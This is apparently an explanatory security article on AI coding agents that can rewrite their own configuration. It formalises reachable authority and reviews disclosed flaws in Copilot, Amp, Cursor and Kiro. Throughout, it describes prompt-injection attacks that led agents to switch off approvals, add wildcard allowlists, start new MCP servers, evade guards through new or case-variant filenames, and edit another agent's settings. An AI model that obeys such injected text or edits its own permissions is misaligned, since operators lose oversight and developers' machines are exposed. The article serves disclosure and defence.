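# Self-modifying agent configuration: when a model or a remote client can change an AI agent's instructions, permissions or tools

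## What an agent's configuration is, and who can write to it

An AI agent is a language model that a program connects to tools and runs in a loop, whereas a chatbot returns text and stops. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the model receives an input and produces an action, such as running a command or querying a database, and the result goes back to the model as the next input. A coding agent asked to fix a failed test will read the code, edit it, run the test, read the output and edit again, perhaps dozens of times without further input from a person.

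An agent's configuration is the set of stored settings that determine its instructions, model, tools, permissions, approval rules, sandbox and logging. Because these settings differ, the same model can be harmless in one installation and able to delete a company's files in another. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is entitled to configure it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, define what a user authorises as the model plus everything that steers it. Under this definition, a new tool or a rewritten instruction can make an old permission out of date even though the session continues under the same name.

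### What the settings hold

An agent's instructions are in its system prompt, the text that the program places before every conversation. This text includes any instruction files the agent loads at start. The agent's tools may come with the product or from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

Permissions determine which tool calls run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each permission rule names a tool and optionally a pattern, such as one file or one family of commands. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes the three effects a rule can have. An "allow" rule lets a matching call run, a "deny" rule refuses it, and an "ask" rule pauses it at an approval prompt until a person consents. A call that no rule covers also requires approval, and if an allow rule and a deny rule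 both match, the deny rule takes precedence. A denylist forbids only what it names, while an allowlist permits only what it names.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent's actions can reach. In Claude Code, the sandbox is not a fully independent layer of protection, because it takes its limits from the permission rules. The file rules set which paths a command may read or write, and the domain rules set which hosts it may contact. The last item is the audit log, which records who changed or did what, when and with what result, for later inspection.

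A system's control plane is the part that changes how the system behaves, as opposed to the part that does its ordinary work. Older server software often keeps the two apart, with different programs and passwords for each. The separation is weaker in agents, because much of their configuration is stored in text files, and editing text files is a large part of a coding agent's work.

### How a setting changes, and who changes it

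Many products allow live reconfiguration, in which a changed setting takes effect in the running system without a new release. There are good reasons for it. An operator who has approved the same harmless command forty times wants to answer "always allow" and be done, and someone away from the desk may want to switch models from a phone. A setting can change in four ways:

1. An API call, in which a program sends the new value to the agent over a network or local connection.
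2. An edit to a settings file that the agent reads at start or watches for changes.
3. A chat command, a line in the conversation that the surrounding program takes as an order to change a setting.
4. An edit to an instruction or memory file, which may leave every permission as it was and still give the model different standing orders the next time it loads the file.

A principal is anyone or anything whose requests a system can accept or refuse. Four kinds of principal write to an agent's configuration: the operator, a remote client (a phone app, a web page, another machine), another program on the same computer, such as a plugin, and the model, through its tools.

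Products usually limit remote clients with scopes, which are named bundles of permissions, such as read, write or admin, that come with a client's credential. A scope is too coarse if "write" covers both the colour theme and the sandbox. Field-level access control decides separately for each setting. Small design choices like these often determine how much a remote client can do. Fei and colleagues read the code of 70 tools that relay Claude Code's approval prompts to a phone, web page or chat. In 37 of them the remote side could send only a decision, in 25 it could also choose from changes to the permission rules that the software proposed, and in five it could write its own changes. They could not determine what the remote side could do in the other three.

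OpenClaw is an open-source assistant whose server (the gateway) accepts configuration changes from remote clients. Its *Security trust model* treats anyone who can modify the configuration as a trusted operator. This rule is coherent for people, but the same document advises operators to "assume the model can be manipulated". Together, the two statements mean that a model with write access to the configuration has an operator's trust when it should not.

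The model can make edits that the operator did not want, even though the agent runs under the operator's account and works at the operator's request. The operating system treats the model's edits as the operator's own. One cause of unwanted edits is prompt injection, in which the model reads text, such as a web page or a comment in a code file, and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The resulting edit is made with the operator's privileges but serves whoever wrote the text. Computer scientists have long called a program that uses one party's authority on behalf of another a confused deputy. Zhang and Zhang therefore treat the model, its memory, its tools and any code it generates as possibly hostile, and place their trust in a monitor that the agent cannot modify. They also allow for changes that nobody intended, where an agent alters itself as a side effect of trying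 to finish a task.

### Authority counts every policy the agent can reach

If an agent's current settings allow it to change them, an operator can't determine everything the agent may do just by listing the actions those settings allow. Call the current settings the policy P, and let A(P) be the set of actions that P allows. If an action in A(P) changes the policy to P′, the agent can take that action and then do anything in A(P′), which may include a further change.

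So start from the operator's policy P₀ and let R(P₀) be the smallest set that contains P₀ and that also contains P′ whenever it contains a policy P with an action in A(P) that turns P into P′. The agent's real authority is the union

T(P₀) = ⋃ A(P), over every P in R(P₀).

T(P₀) always includes A(P₀). The two are equal only if no reachable policy allows anything that P₀ did not.

A simplified agent configuration has three settings with two values each, which makes eight possible policies. When approval is on, every command waits for a person's consent. When the sandbox is on, commands can touch only the project's own files. The third setting determines whether the agent may write its settings without anyone's consent.

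| Approval | Sandbox | Real authority if the agent may not write settings | Real authority if it may |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | commands inside the sandbox, each with consent | any command, without consent |
| on | off | any command, each with consent | any command, without consent |
| off | on | commands inside the sandbox, without consent | any command, without consent |
| off | off | any command, without consent | any command, without consent |

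Starting from the top row, an agent that may write settings can turn off approval and then the sandbox, which gives it everything in the bottom row. It can also reach all eight policies from every other starting point in the last column, so T has the same value whatever the operator chose for approval and sandbox. The approval prompt and the sandbox therefore provide no protection while the agent may write its settings.

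The permission to change an agent's settings is rarely labelled as such. An agent that can freely edit files in a folder can also change its own settings if its settings file is in that folder. Agents in GitHub Copilot, Amp and Cursor have all edited their own settings files. An agent effectively lacks this permission if every change to its settings requires approval from a person who actually reads the prompt.

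T is an upper bound on what could happen, not a forecast. The closest published version of this argument is by Zhang and Zhang, who define the least set of permission grants that an agent could bring about from its initial one, take the union of everything those grants cover, and prove that no run of the agent has effects outside that union. They note that some of what lies inside it may be unattainable in practice. T arguably overstates the danger of accidents, since an agent that needs two edits before it can do damage is less likely to do so by accident than an agent with no limits. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that keeping the currently active permissions low can reduce expected harm even where it leaves the worst case unchanged. But when prompt injection is possible, an attacker may be choosing the edits, so the worst case is the one to plan for.

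Fei and colleagues state the same condition in terms of refusals. A system that accepts changes to its policy is safe exactly when every policy it can reach still refuses everything the operator's first policy refused. Claude Code did not meet this condition. It lets plugins and remote services answer approval prompts, and its documentation says that no answer can override a deny rule. That was true of each single decision, but an answer could also carry a change to the rules, and the software applied changes that deleted the operator's deny rules. In the main experiments, the agent then read a forbidden file in all six runs on every answer route, and in none of the control runs where the answer carried no such change. The strict sandbox did not help, because its limits came from the deleted rule. Rules in the managed tier, which an administrator controls and no answer can change, held every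 time. The flaw was still present in the latest release the researchers tested, and they advise operators to keep their deny rules in the managed tier until the vendor fixes it.

One way to keep T small is for the operator to remove the write permission. Another is for the software to accept only changes that tighten the policy, so that every check still refuses at least what it refused before. Fei and colleagues prove that software with no record of who wrote which rule cannot safely accept any other change. Of the 2,227 marketplace plugins they examined, only two sent policy changes, and both would keep working under this restriction.

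Zhang and Zhang let permissions change more freely. The user fixes a ceiling B when first granting permissions, and the monitor replaces every later proposal P with the part of P that lies inside B. The agent's permissions can then rise and fall with the task while their union stays within B. All of this depends on the agent being unable to edit the ceiling or the monitor. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that an agent that can redesign its own architecture can also redesign any guardrail or permission check in that architecture.

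### What an algorithm can decide in advance

A person can list eight policies by hand, but the list may have no end if commands can create new users, files and rules. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program), a column for each object, and the subject's rights to that object in each cell. Commands check that certain rights are present, then add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and every starting table, whether a given right will ever appear in a cell that lacked it. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a general-purpose computer, so that the right appears in such a cell exactly when the machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can predict for every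 machine.

Safety is decidable for some restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation. They showed that safety is also decidable when no command can create anything, though deciding it probably takes exponential time. In the same year, 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size, as O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* recounts. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in Harrison and colleagues' paper, neither of which affects the undecidability proof. They give a small example that is easy to decide, in which the only command that grants the right to read requires someone who already has that right, so if nobody has it at the start, nobody ever will.

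Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, report a similar pair of results for agents with tools: safety is undecidable in general, and decidable but intractable when memory and running time are limited. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, goes further and concludes that nobody can quantify an agent's risk beforehand. Harrison and colleagues thought their own theorem only obliged people who verify systems to work on restricted or individual cases. Agent configuration can be restricted in this way. Nobody can work out everything an agent with a command line might do, but an operator can keep the set of writable settings small enough to list, or set a fixed limit that needs no analysis.

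### Three harms

A configuration change can hurt the operator in three ways, which do not always occur together. One is that the agent can immediately do things in the current session that it could not do before. Turning off approval prompts until the end of the session carries only this risk.

Another harm is that a change can persist after a restart. According to Lin and colleagues, a reset clears a successful injection if the agent's components stay fixed, but when an agent writes to its own memory or tools, the same injected text can outlast the session without the attacker returning. An edit to an instruction file may steer every later conversation even if it adds no permissions. In the Claude Code experiments the change caused both harms, since the deleted rule was still missing in the next session, when the remote service was no longer connected.

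The third is loss of the record. The most obvious case is switching off the log, which need not give the agent any new ability. Information can also be lost without tampering if the record never included who made each change. Claude Code stores each rule as a line of text with no field for its author, so a deletion by a remote service leaves the same trace as a deletion by the operator. If a plugin made the change and the operator later uninstalls the plugin, the software cannot find or undo the change.

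## GitHub Copilot, Amp and Cursor: agents that edited their own settings files

In the summer of 2025, security researchers reported that GitHub Copilot, Amp and Cursor could each write to a file that controlled their own approvals or tools without asking first. Each vendor fixed the flaw within weeks. In September, one of the researchers showed that an agent could make the same edit to another agent's files.

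### GitHub Copilot: approvals that depended on a project file

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), the code editor made by GitHub's parent company, Microsoft. In agent mode, Copilot edits files in the open project, known as the workspace, and runs commands in a terminal. In mid-2025, it normally asked the developer before running a command, but not before writing a file in the workspace.

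A VS Code project can keep its own settings in a file inside the project folder, so that everyone who works on it gets the same indentation or test runner. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a project setting that turned on automatic approval for every tool, which let Copilot run commands and browse the web without confirmation. The feature was experimental, but the ordinary release included it on Windows, macOS and Linux.

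Copilot could therefore turn off the approvals with one permitted action, adding the line to the project's settings file or creating the file if there was none. VS Code applied the change immediately, and the next command ran without approval. In Rehberger's demonstration, the instruction to change the settings came from a prompt injection in a source file that the developer had asked Copilot about. He also pointed out that an attacker who could run commands this way could plant the same injected text in the developer's other projects to reach anyone who later downloaded them.

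The developer could review the edit only after it had taken effect. In GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a researcher who had assessed Copilot for the company explained that its edit tool saved each change to disk before showing the buttons to keep or undo it. Pressing "keep" therefore did nothing, and any program watching the file had already picked up the change. In May 2025, the researcher had found a related flaw in which Copilot edited the developer's personal settings and a program of the attacker's choice started before anyone could respond. The VS Code team had chosen to save edits automatically so that the agent could work through several files step by step. This is sensible for source code, which usually does nothing until someone runs it.

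GitHub's researcher found that text returned by a tool could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time. The models often ignored a bare instruction but followed it once the attacker phrased it to resemble the surrounding prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 was the hardest to mislead, but the researcher could still do it reliably.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, told him some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and published a fix on 12 August. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) rates it 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and credits Rehberger, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, who found it independently. Microsoft knew of no attacks using the flaw and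 thought them unlikely.

The advisory lists only one affected product, Visual Studio 2022 in versions before 17.14.12, and MITRE's catalogue entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives the same range. Rehberger's demonstrations were all in VS Code, a separate Microsoft editor. A developer who checked only the listed versions would not have learned that VS Code was affected, or which release of it was safe.

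Microsoft first stopped VS Code's agent from editing files outside the workspace, while confirmation for sensitive files was still in the preview build. That confirmation reached all users on 11 September in VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). Copilot then had to ask before editing common system folders, files outside the workspace and dotfiles (files and folders whose names begin with a dot, which by convention hold configuration). Microsoft also renamed the setting that approves everything and deliberately did not carry over old values, so anyone who had turned it on, knowingly or not, had to do so again and click through a warning. The team had noticed people enabling it "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences", some mistakenly believing that automatic approval of terminal commands required it.

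### Amp: settings outside the project, but within reach

Amp, a coding agent built by Sourcegraph, kept its settings in the developer's personal VS Code settings file, which is outside any project. Rehberger considers this the better place for them because most agents can write only inside the project folder. But he reported in Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* that Amp could also write files outside that folder, again without approval, so the location gave no protection.

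One important setting in that file was the allowlist of commands that Amp could run without asking. The agent could approve a command for itself by adding an entry to the list, and a single wildcard entry could approve every command. The other was the list of MCP servers. Each entry names a program, and Amp started that program as soon as the entry appeared, so an attacker could run code without changing the allowlist.

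Either change could also have affected the developer's other projects, because a personal settings file normally applies to everything the developer opens. Rehberger noted that the model could have made such an edit even without an attacker. He found the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within a few days of his report.

Amp and Copilot kept their settings in different places, but both failed because the agent could write to the files its settings came from. Copilot's settings were in the project, while Amp could also write to files outside the project, including its settings.

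### Cursor: a guard on edits that missed new files

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can read the same project settings file as VS Code. Unlike Copilot, it already had a rule for sensitive files in the summer of 2025. The agent could write ordinary project files freely but needed approval to edit a dotfile. GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025), the public record of CVE-2025-54130, reports that in versions before 1.3.9 the rule covered only existing dotfiles, so the agent could create a new one without approval. If a project had no settings file, an injected instruction could make the agent create one and then run code on the developer's machine.

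Cursor asked for approval before its agent edited an existing settings file, but not before it created a new one. This exposed projects that had never needed custom settings. They ran on the defaults, and the agent could replace those with any settings it liked by creating the file. The rule probably looked complete to whoever wrote it, because editing a file can destroy someone's work, while creating one overwrites nothing.

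GitHub, which issued the record on 5 August 2025, scored the flaw 7.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.8. Both assumed the same damage but disagreed on how hard the attack was and whether the attacker needed some access beforehand. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had no evidence of exploitation at the time. A companion record published the same day, MITRE (2025), covers the same gap for the file that lists Cursor's MCP servers.

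The two vendors' records also classify the flaws differently. Microsoft filed the Copilot flaw as command injection, which means that software fails to neutralise special characters in its input. The Cursor record lists improper authorisation, which describes both flaws better, because the line that disabled Copilot's approvals was valid and would have been harmless if nobody but the developer had been able to write it.

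Three months later, Microsoft had to fix the same mistake in Copilot. VS Code's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), published on 11 November, describes a way around the confirmation added in September. An agent that followed injected text could still get a sensitive file past the check, so Copilot Chat 0.32.5 began guarding new files in the same way as modified ones. The same version fixed a path traversal flaw, Microsoft's CVE-2025-62449, in which a file path leads somewhere other than the location checked. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) records another way around the protections, with a score of 5.0.

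Roo Code, another coding agent, protected the `.vscode` folder but overlooked `.code-workspace` files, which can hold the same settings and tasks, according to GitHub's *Potential Remote Code Execution via .code-workspace* (2025). All of these guards were denylists of files, and each failed on something its developers had not thought to list: a new file, an oddly written path or a second file type. OpenClaw had a similar series of failures with a denylist of settings, which a later section covers.

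### One agent can change another's settings

By September 2025 several vendors had stopped their agents from overwriting their own configuration without permission. But many developers run two or three agents on the same project, to compare results or to have one check another's work. Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, published on Embrace The Red, shows how one agent can change another's configuration. A prompt injection makes Copilot write to Claude Code's configuration in the same project. When the developer next starts Claude Code, it loads the altered configuration and runs the attacker's program. Claude Code could in turn rewrite Copilot's settings.

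A rule against agents editing their own settings does not stop one agent from editing another's. Copilot treats Claude Code's configuration as an ordinary project file. Claude Code's own rule restricts only what Claude Code writes, and Claude Code may not even be running when Copilot changes the file. When Claude Code next starts, it cannot tell whether the developer or Copilot made the edit.

The size of the gap is easy to count. For each agent *a*, let W(*a*) be the files it can write without approval and C(*a*) the files it loads as settings or instructions. No agent on the machine can change any agent's configuration without approval if

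W(*a*) ∩ C(*b*) = ∅, for every pair of agents *a* and *b*, including *a* = *b*.

With *n* agents there are *n*² such conditions, and a rule about an agent's own settings secures only the *n* where *a* and *b* are the same. That leaves two of four conditions open with two agents, and six of nine with three. An attacker needs only one open condition, provided the developer later runs the agent whose files were changed. Adding an agent also makes the agents already installed more dangerous, even though they haven't changed.

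Requiring approval for all dotfiles, whichever program they belong to, closes much of this gap, and Rehberger called it the most practical step. But agents also load instruction files whose names do not start with a dot, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, and the rule does not cover those. The VS Code release that introduced confirmation for dotfiles also began loading `AGENTS.md` automatically from a project's top folder.

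The demonstration's success on Copilot is a little puzzling, since the files were mostly dotfiles and Microsoft had added confirmation for those earlier in the month. Rehberger may have tested an older release. The flaw with newly created files, which Microsoft did not fix until November, would also explain it, but that is an inference from the dates.

Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which judged it not severe enough to need immediate servicing but said the team might look into better mitigations. That judgement is partly supported by the attack's requirements: it needs a second agent and a developer who later starts it, and the program that finally runs the attacker's code comes from another company. But the outcome is the same as in CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft had rated "Important", and Copilot makes the edit that allows it. The delay arguably also makes the attack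 harder to notice, because the developer sees the effect in a different program from the one that read the injected text.

In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, the developer and blogger Willison (2025) concluded that he should habitually run such agents in a locked-down container, a kind of sandbox. This would protect the rest of his machine, but it would not protect two agents in the same container from each other. Separate containers would not fully protect them either if both agents can write to a shared project folder.

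### Defences in current products

Vendors now combine several controls, most of which existed in some form by the end of 2025. The most common is requiring approval before an agent edits a sensitive file. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* gives an example that approves edits automatically except to JSON files in `.vscode` folders and to files named `.env`, which often hold passwords. The prompt appears before the agent saves the edit, so the developer can reject it first. Snowflake, a data company with its own coding agent, has a longer default list in its *Permission modes* documentation. The list includes `.code-workspace` files, the type that Roo Code missed, and everything in the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its data.

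Microsoft documents the limits of this control. It covers the agent's edit tools, but a terminal command can still write to the same file. It also does not apply if the developer has chosen to allow everything or has saved an approval for that exact file. Terminal commands have separate approval rules, which VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because the software cannot always recognise what a command will do.

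A stricter version is the protected path, a file or folder that the agent cannot write to. In the code editor Zed, a developer can list patterns that block matching tool calls, and no other pattern can override them. This protection doesn't rely on someone reading every approval prompt carefully, but it also stops the agent from editing the file when the developer wants it to.

Organisations can also set approval rules centrally instead of on each developer's machine. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a policy that stops developers from switching off approvals in Copilot. The organisation keeps the policy in its own private repository, and Copilot fetches and applies it, so editing a file in the developer's project doesn't change it. In VS Code, the forbidden options are greyed out in the menu. The policy is available only on Copilot's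 business and enterprise plans, which leaves out people who work alone.

Managed settings have the same cross-agent problem, because VS Code can now run Claude and OpenAI's Codex as well as Copilot, and those two cannot enforce Copilot's policies. According to the VS Code security guidance, Microsoft disables both wherever the policies apply, unless an administrator makes an exception. An exception lets the other agent run but does not make it enforce the policies. Presumably, the policies do not apply at all to an agent that the developer installed outside VS Code.

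In current Copilot sessions, when a developer chooses "always allow" for a command or a website, VS Code saves the choice in the developer's personal settings and passes it to the program that runs the agent. It does not pass on the project's settings, so a line in a project file no longer affects those approvals. This removes the cause of the original Copilot flaw. As Amp showed, it works only if the agent cannot write to the personal settings file either.

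The last control is a sandbox for terminal commands, still in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows. It still applies when approvals are off. It would not have prevented any of the edits, but it would have limited what the attacker's commands could reach afterwards, as long as the agent could not also turn it off by editing its settings. An organisation can prevent that by making the sandbox compulsory.

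Applied to the four failures, the controls would have done the following:

| Control | Copilot: project settings | Amp: personal settings | Cursor: newly created file | Another agent's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for sensitive files | Stops it, if the developer reads the prompt | Stops it, if the list covers files outside the project | Stops it only if the rule covers new files | Stops it only if the list includes the other agent's files |
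| Protected paths | Stops it | Stops it, if the list covers files outside the project | Stops it only if the rule covers new files | Stops it only if the list includes the other agent's files |
| Managed policy against skipping approvals | Stops it | Stops it only if the policy also fixes the permitted commands and MCP servers | Keeps approvals on, but other settings in the file may still run code | Stops it only if the other agent obeys the policy |
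| Settings where the agent cannot write | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Protects settings, but not instruction files in the project |
| Sandbox for commands | Limits the damage | Limits commands, but may not cover MCP servers | Limits commands | Helps only if the other agent has one too |

Moving the settings out of the agent's reach works best, because it doesn't depend on a complete list of files or on an attentive reader. It is also the hardest to apply fully, because projects have good reasons to keep their own settings, and instruction files are useful largely because they come with the project.

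### What a developer accepts by letting an agent write files

Vendors can fairly object that a developer who lets an agent write files unsupervised has already accepted much of this risk. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* comes close to this position. It warns that agents running on a developer's own machine without isolation can be manipulated into stealing data or running unwanted commands, and it advises checking every tool call before approving it. A reply on Microsoft's community site recommends treating Copilot's agent mode as if it had the developer's own permissions.

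There is a good technical argument behind this. Suppose a developer has approved the command `npm run build`, which is Microsoft's own example of a command worth approving for repeated use. That command runs a script defined in the project's `package.json` file. An agent that can edit `package.json` can insert an attacker's code there and run it with the approved command, without changing any approval settings. If ordinary project files allow this, guarding the settings file may seem to block only one of several routes of attack.

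But this route works only if the developer has given an approval, and changing the settings does not require one. Code that an agent writes usually does nothing until someone runs it. Before then, the developer or a colleague may read it, or a prompt may appear when the agent tries to run it. Turning off approvals removes that prompt, and so removes a chance for someone to notice the problem. A malicious build script also affects just that build, whereas Copilot's setting covered every tool for as long as the line stayed in the file.

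Mistral's coding agent has a default mode that approves file edits automatically but still asks before running commands. A developer who picks that mode accepts unreviewed edits on the understanding that commands will bring up a prompt. If an edit can turn off that prompt, the developer has in effect approved commands without being told.

The vendors' own advisories support this reading, since both vendors treated consent to automatic edits as limited. The Roo Code flaw worked only if the developer had turned on automatic approval of file writes, and its maintainers still rated it "High". In 2026 Microsoft published *CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, an advisory on a flaw that let Copilot write outside the workspace, again only for users who had turned on automatic approval of edits. Microsoft counted it as a vulnerability because the agent could change files the user had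 not meant it to change.

The objection holds for a developer who has chosen to allow everything, since there are no approvals left to remove. It also shows that the line between code and settings is in the wrong place. Snowflake's default list requires approval before edits to `package.json` and to `build.rs`, a script that runs automatically when someone builds a Rust project. Both files belong on the list, even though neither is a settings file for the agent, because other programs act on their contents without anyone making that decision at the time.

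## Kiro and Cursor: agents that gave themselves new tools

An agent that can edit its own settings may be able to add tools as well as remove approval prompts. In 2025, Amp's agent could add tools by adding an MCP server to its settings, and so could the agents in Cursor and in Kiro, a code editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cursor and AWS each released a fix that summer, but each later had to strengthen the protection of the same file because the first fix could be bypassed.

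### How an agent gets its tools

A settings file, often called `mcp.json`, usually lists an agent's MCP servers. A local server's entry gives a name and the command that starts it, while a remote server's entry gives a web address. When the agent's software loads the file, it starts each local server as an ordinary program on the developer's computer and connects to each remote one. It then requests a list of tools from every server, with each tool's name, plain-language description and inputs. The software passes this list to the model, which picks a tool by its description. The model returns the tool's name and inputs, and the software forwards them to the server.

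Adding a local server therefore runs a program before the model has called any tool, so permission rules for tool calls have nothing to check. The program has the developer's privileges and may run outside the sandbox that limits the agent's commands. Adding a remote server starts no program on the developer's machine, but the model will read the server's descriptions and may send it data.

Editing a tool's description can change what the agent does even if no permission changes. Suppose a developer has allowed a tool that searches a company's documentation. Whoever runs the server then adds a sentence to the description, telling the model to include the file it is working on in every search. The permission rule still matches because the tool has the same name. In the earlier notation, the policy P and the permitted actions A(P) are unchanged, but the model now chooses different actions from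 that set. Listing the agent's permissions will not reveal this kind of change.

### Kiro in 2025: a fix for one of two modes

Johann Rehberger tested Kiro on 15 July 2025, the day AWS released it. He reported in Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* that the agent could write files without approval, including two that determined what it could run. One was the project's VS Code settings file, which listed the commands Kiro could run without a prompt. Kiro could add any command to that list, or add a single wildcard that allowed every command. The other was the MCP settings file, where Rehberger's injected text made Kiro add a server. The server's program ran as soon as Kiro saved the file.

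AWS released a partial fix in version 0.1.42 on 1 August. Kiro's default mode, Autopilot, applies the agent's edits immediately, while Supervised mode has the developer review them. According to AWS's October bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the flaw had worked in both modes, but the new version required confirmation only in Supervised mode. Anyone who kept the default was still exposed. The bulletin lists 0.1.42 as the affected version of Kiro, which may be a slip but was accurate for Autopilot users.

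The bulletin also states that an attacker needed "local system access" to inject the instructions. This seems too narrow. Rehberger put his text in a comment in a source file and noted that it could also arrive in an uploaded image or a tool's response. A developer who downloads someone else's project can bring in such a comment, so the attacker doesn't need access to the developer's machine.

AWS did not explain in the bulletin why it left Autopilot unchanged. It may have reasoned that developers who use Autopilot have agreed to unreviewed edits, but many of them probably never chose a mode.

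### Kiro in 2026: the same file again

Six months later, the agent could still write to the MCP settings file in Autopilot. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) described an attack that the security companies Intezer and Kodem Security had found together. A developer asked Kiro to fetch a web page that looked like ordinary documentation but contained hidden instructions. Kiro asked for permission to fetch the page, and the developer agreed. The agent then added a server to its MCP settings without asking, and Kiro reloaded the file and started the server's program.

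In some cases a pop-up asked the developer to approve the changed MCP settings, but Kiro reloaded them whatever the developer answered. Such a prompt may be worse than none, because a developer who clicks "no" has reason to think the program did not start.

Fishbein reports that the attack worked within one or two attempts. In the published demonstration, however, the developer told Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions", which makes it much harder for the model to distinguish the user's wishes from the page's text. Fishbein also claims that asking for a summary would be enough, but gives no separate success rate for that. The missing check on the file was a flaw whichever request the developer made.

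Intezer reported the problem on 11 February 2026. On 3 April AWS replied that the latest release contained a fix, but did not name the version. The researchers confirmed that version 0.11.130 stopped the attack, and published their findings on 20 July. AWS decided not to issue a CVE, and The Hacker News' *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config* (2026) found none in the US National Vulnerability Database on 21 July.

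Kiro has a CVE from the same period, CVE-2026-10591, but it came from a different report. The security company Cymulate had written to AWS on 2 February, nine days before Intezer did. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) explains that Kiro's agent could write to `.vscode/tasks.json`, a file of project commands, some of which can run automatically when a developer opens the folder. The editor asked developers whether they trusted a folder before running anything in it, but only once, so the agent's later edits triggered no further warning.

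AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), published on 2 June, attributes the flaw to insufficient restrictions on the agent's file-writing tool and says version 0.11 fixes it. GCVE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) lists scores of 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.6 under CVSS 4.0, and reports that CISA had no evidence of exploitation.

The two reports described the same weakness in the same tool, and the 0.11 releases fixed both. A company that tracks its software by CVE number would have learned of only one. The missing CVE probably did little harm here, because updating for the published one would also have installed the MCP fix. The 2025 flaw had no CVE either, so a company relying on CVE numbers had no warning that Autopilot was still exposed.

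### Why the flaw came back

AWS had tied the first check to Supervised mode, although the danger came from changes to `mcp.json`. Supervised mode was also a poor place for the check. AWS's *Privacy and security* explains that in both modes the agent saves its changes to disk as it works, and that in Supervised mode the developer reviews them after the agent's turn ends. Rejecting a change restores the old file but, as with Copilot's "keep" button, comes too late to stop a program that started when the agent saved `mcp.json`. Kiro's documentation now warns, in a line that The Hacker News quotes, that Supervised mode is "a code review workflow, not a security control".

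Since version 0.11, Kiro has required approval in both modes before the agent writes to a protected path. The list of protected paths covers any file named `mcp.json`, everything in `.vscode` folders, the `.code-workspace` files that Roo Code had left unprotected, and Git's own data. It applies to both new and existing files. It is still a denylist, and presumably has the same gap as VS Code's for commands that the developer has already trusted.

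Kiro 1.0 reversed the default. According to AWS's *Capability-based permissions*, an agent with no rules set can read the project's files and run Git commands that change nothing, and anything else brings up a prompt. The permission rules are now in the developer's home folder, outside the project, as Rehberger recommended for trusted commands in July 2025. The rules file is not on the published list of protected paths, so a developer who allows the agent to write anywhere may be relying on Kiro's built-in restrictions to protect it. The documentation mentions these restrictions but does not list them.

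### Cursor: a new server, and an old name with a new command

Cursor's protection for sensitive files did not cover newly created ones, which left the MCP settings open to a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-54135. If a project had no `.cursor/mcp.json`, an injected instruction could make the agent create one, and Cursor would start any program listed in the file. SecurityWeek gives the flaw a score of 8.6 and credits Aim Labs with discovering it. Aim Labs also found that a suggested edit to the file took effect before the developer accepted it. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9.

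Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* describes a later failure of the guard. Cursor 1.6.23 and earlier checked file names case-sensitively, but many computers treat `mcp.json` and `MCP.json` as the same file. The agent could therefore change the protected file without approval by capitalizing its name differently. Version 1.7 fixed the check.

CVE-2025-54136, which the security company Check Point disclosed in August 2025, can be exploited without prompt injection. Many teams share their MCP settings in the project's repository. Cursor asked each developer to approve a server the first time it appeared, then remembered the approval under the server's name. Anyone who could change the shared file could add a harmless server, wait for colleagues to approve it and then replace its command. Cursor then ran the new command every time those colleagues opened the project, without asking again. Since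 version 1.3, Cursor has asked for approval again when a server's entry changes.

Guarding the agent's writes would not have prevented this, because the changed file reaches the developer's machine through an ordinary Git update and the agent writes nothing. It would help if Cursor, when loading the file, compared the command it is about to run with the one the developer approved.

Checking settings at loading also helps when agents can edit one another's settings. If each of *n* agents checks its own settings as it loads them, *n* checks replace the *n*² conditions that guards on writing must meet. The check works the same way whether another agent, a colleague or the developer made the edit. The record of what the developer approved must be stored where none of the agents can write, or an attacker can change it too.

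### When a server changes its tools during a session

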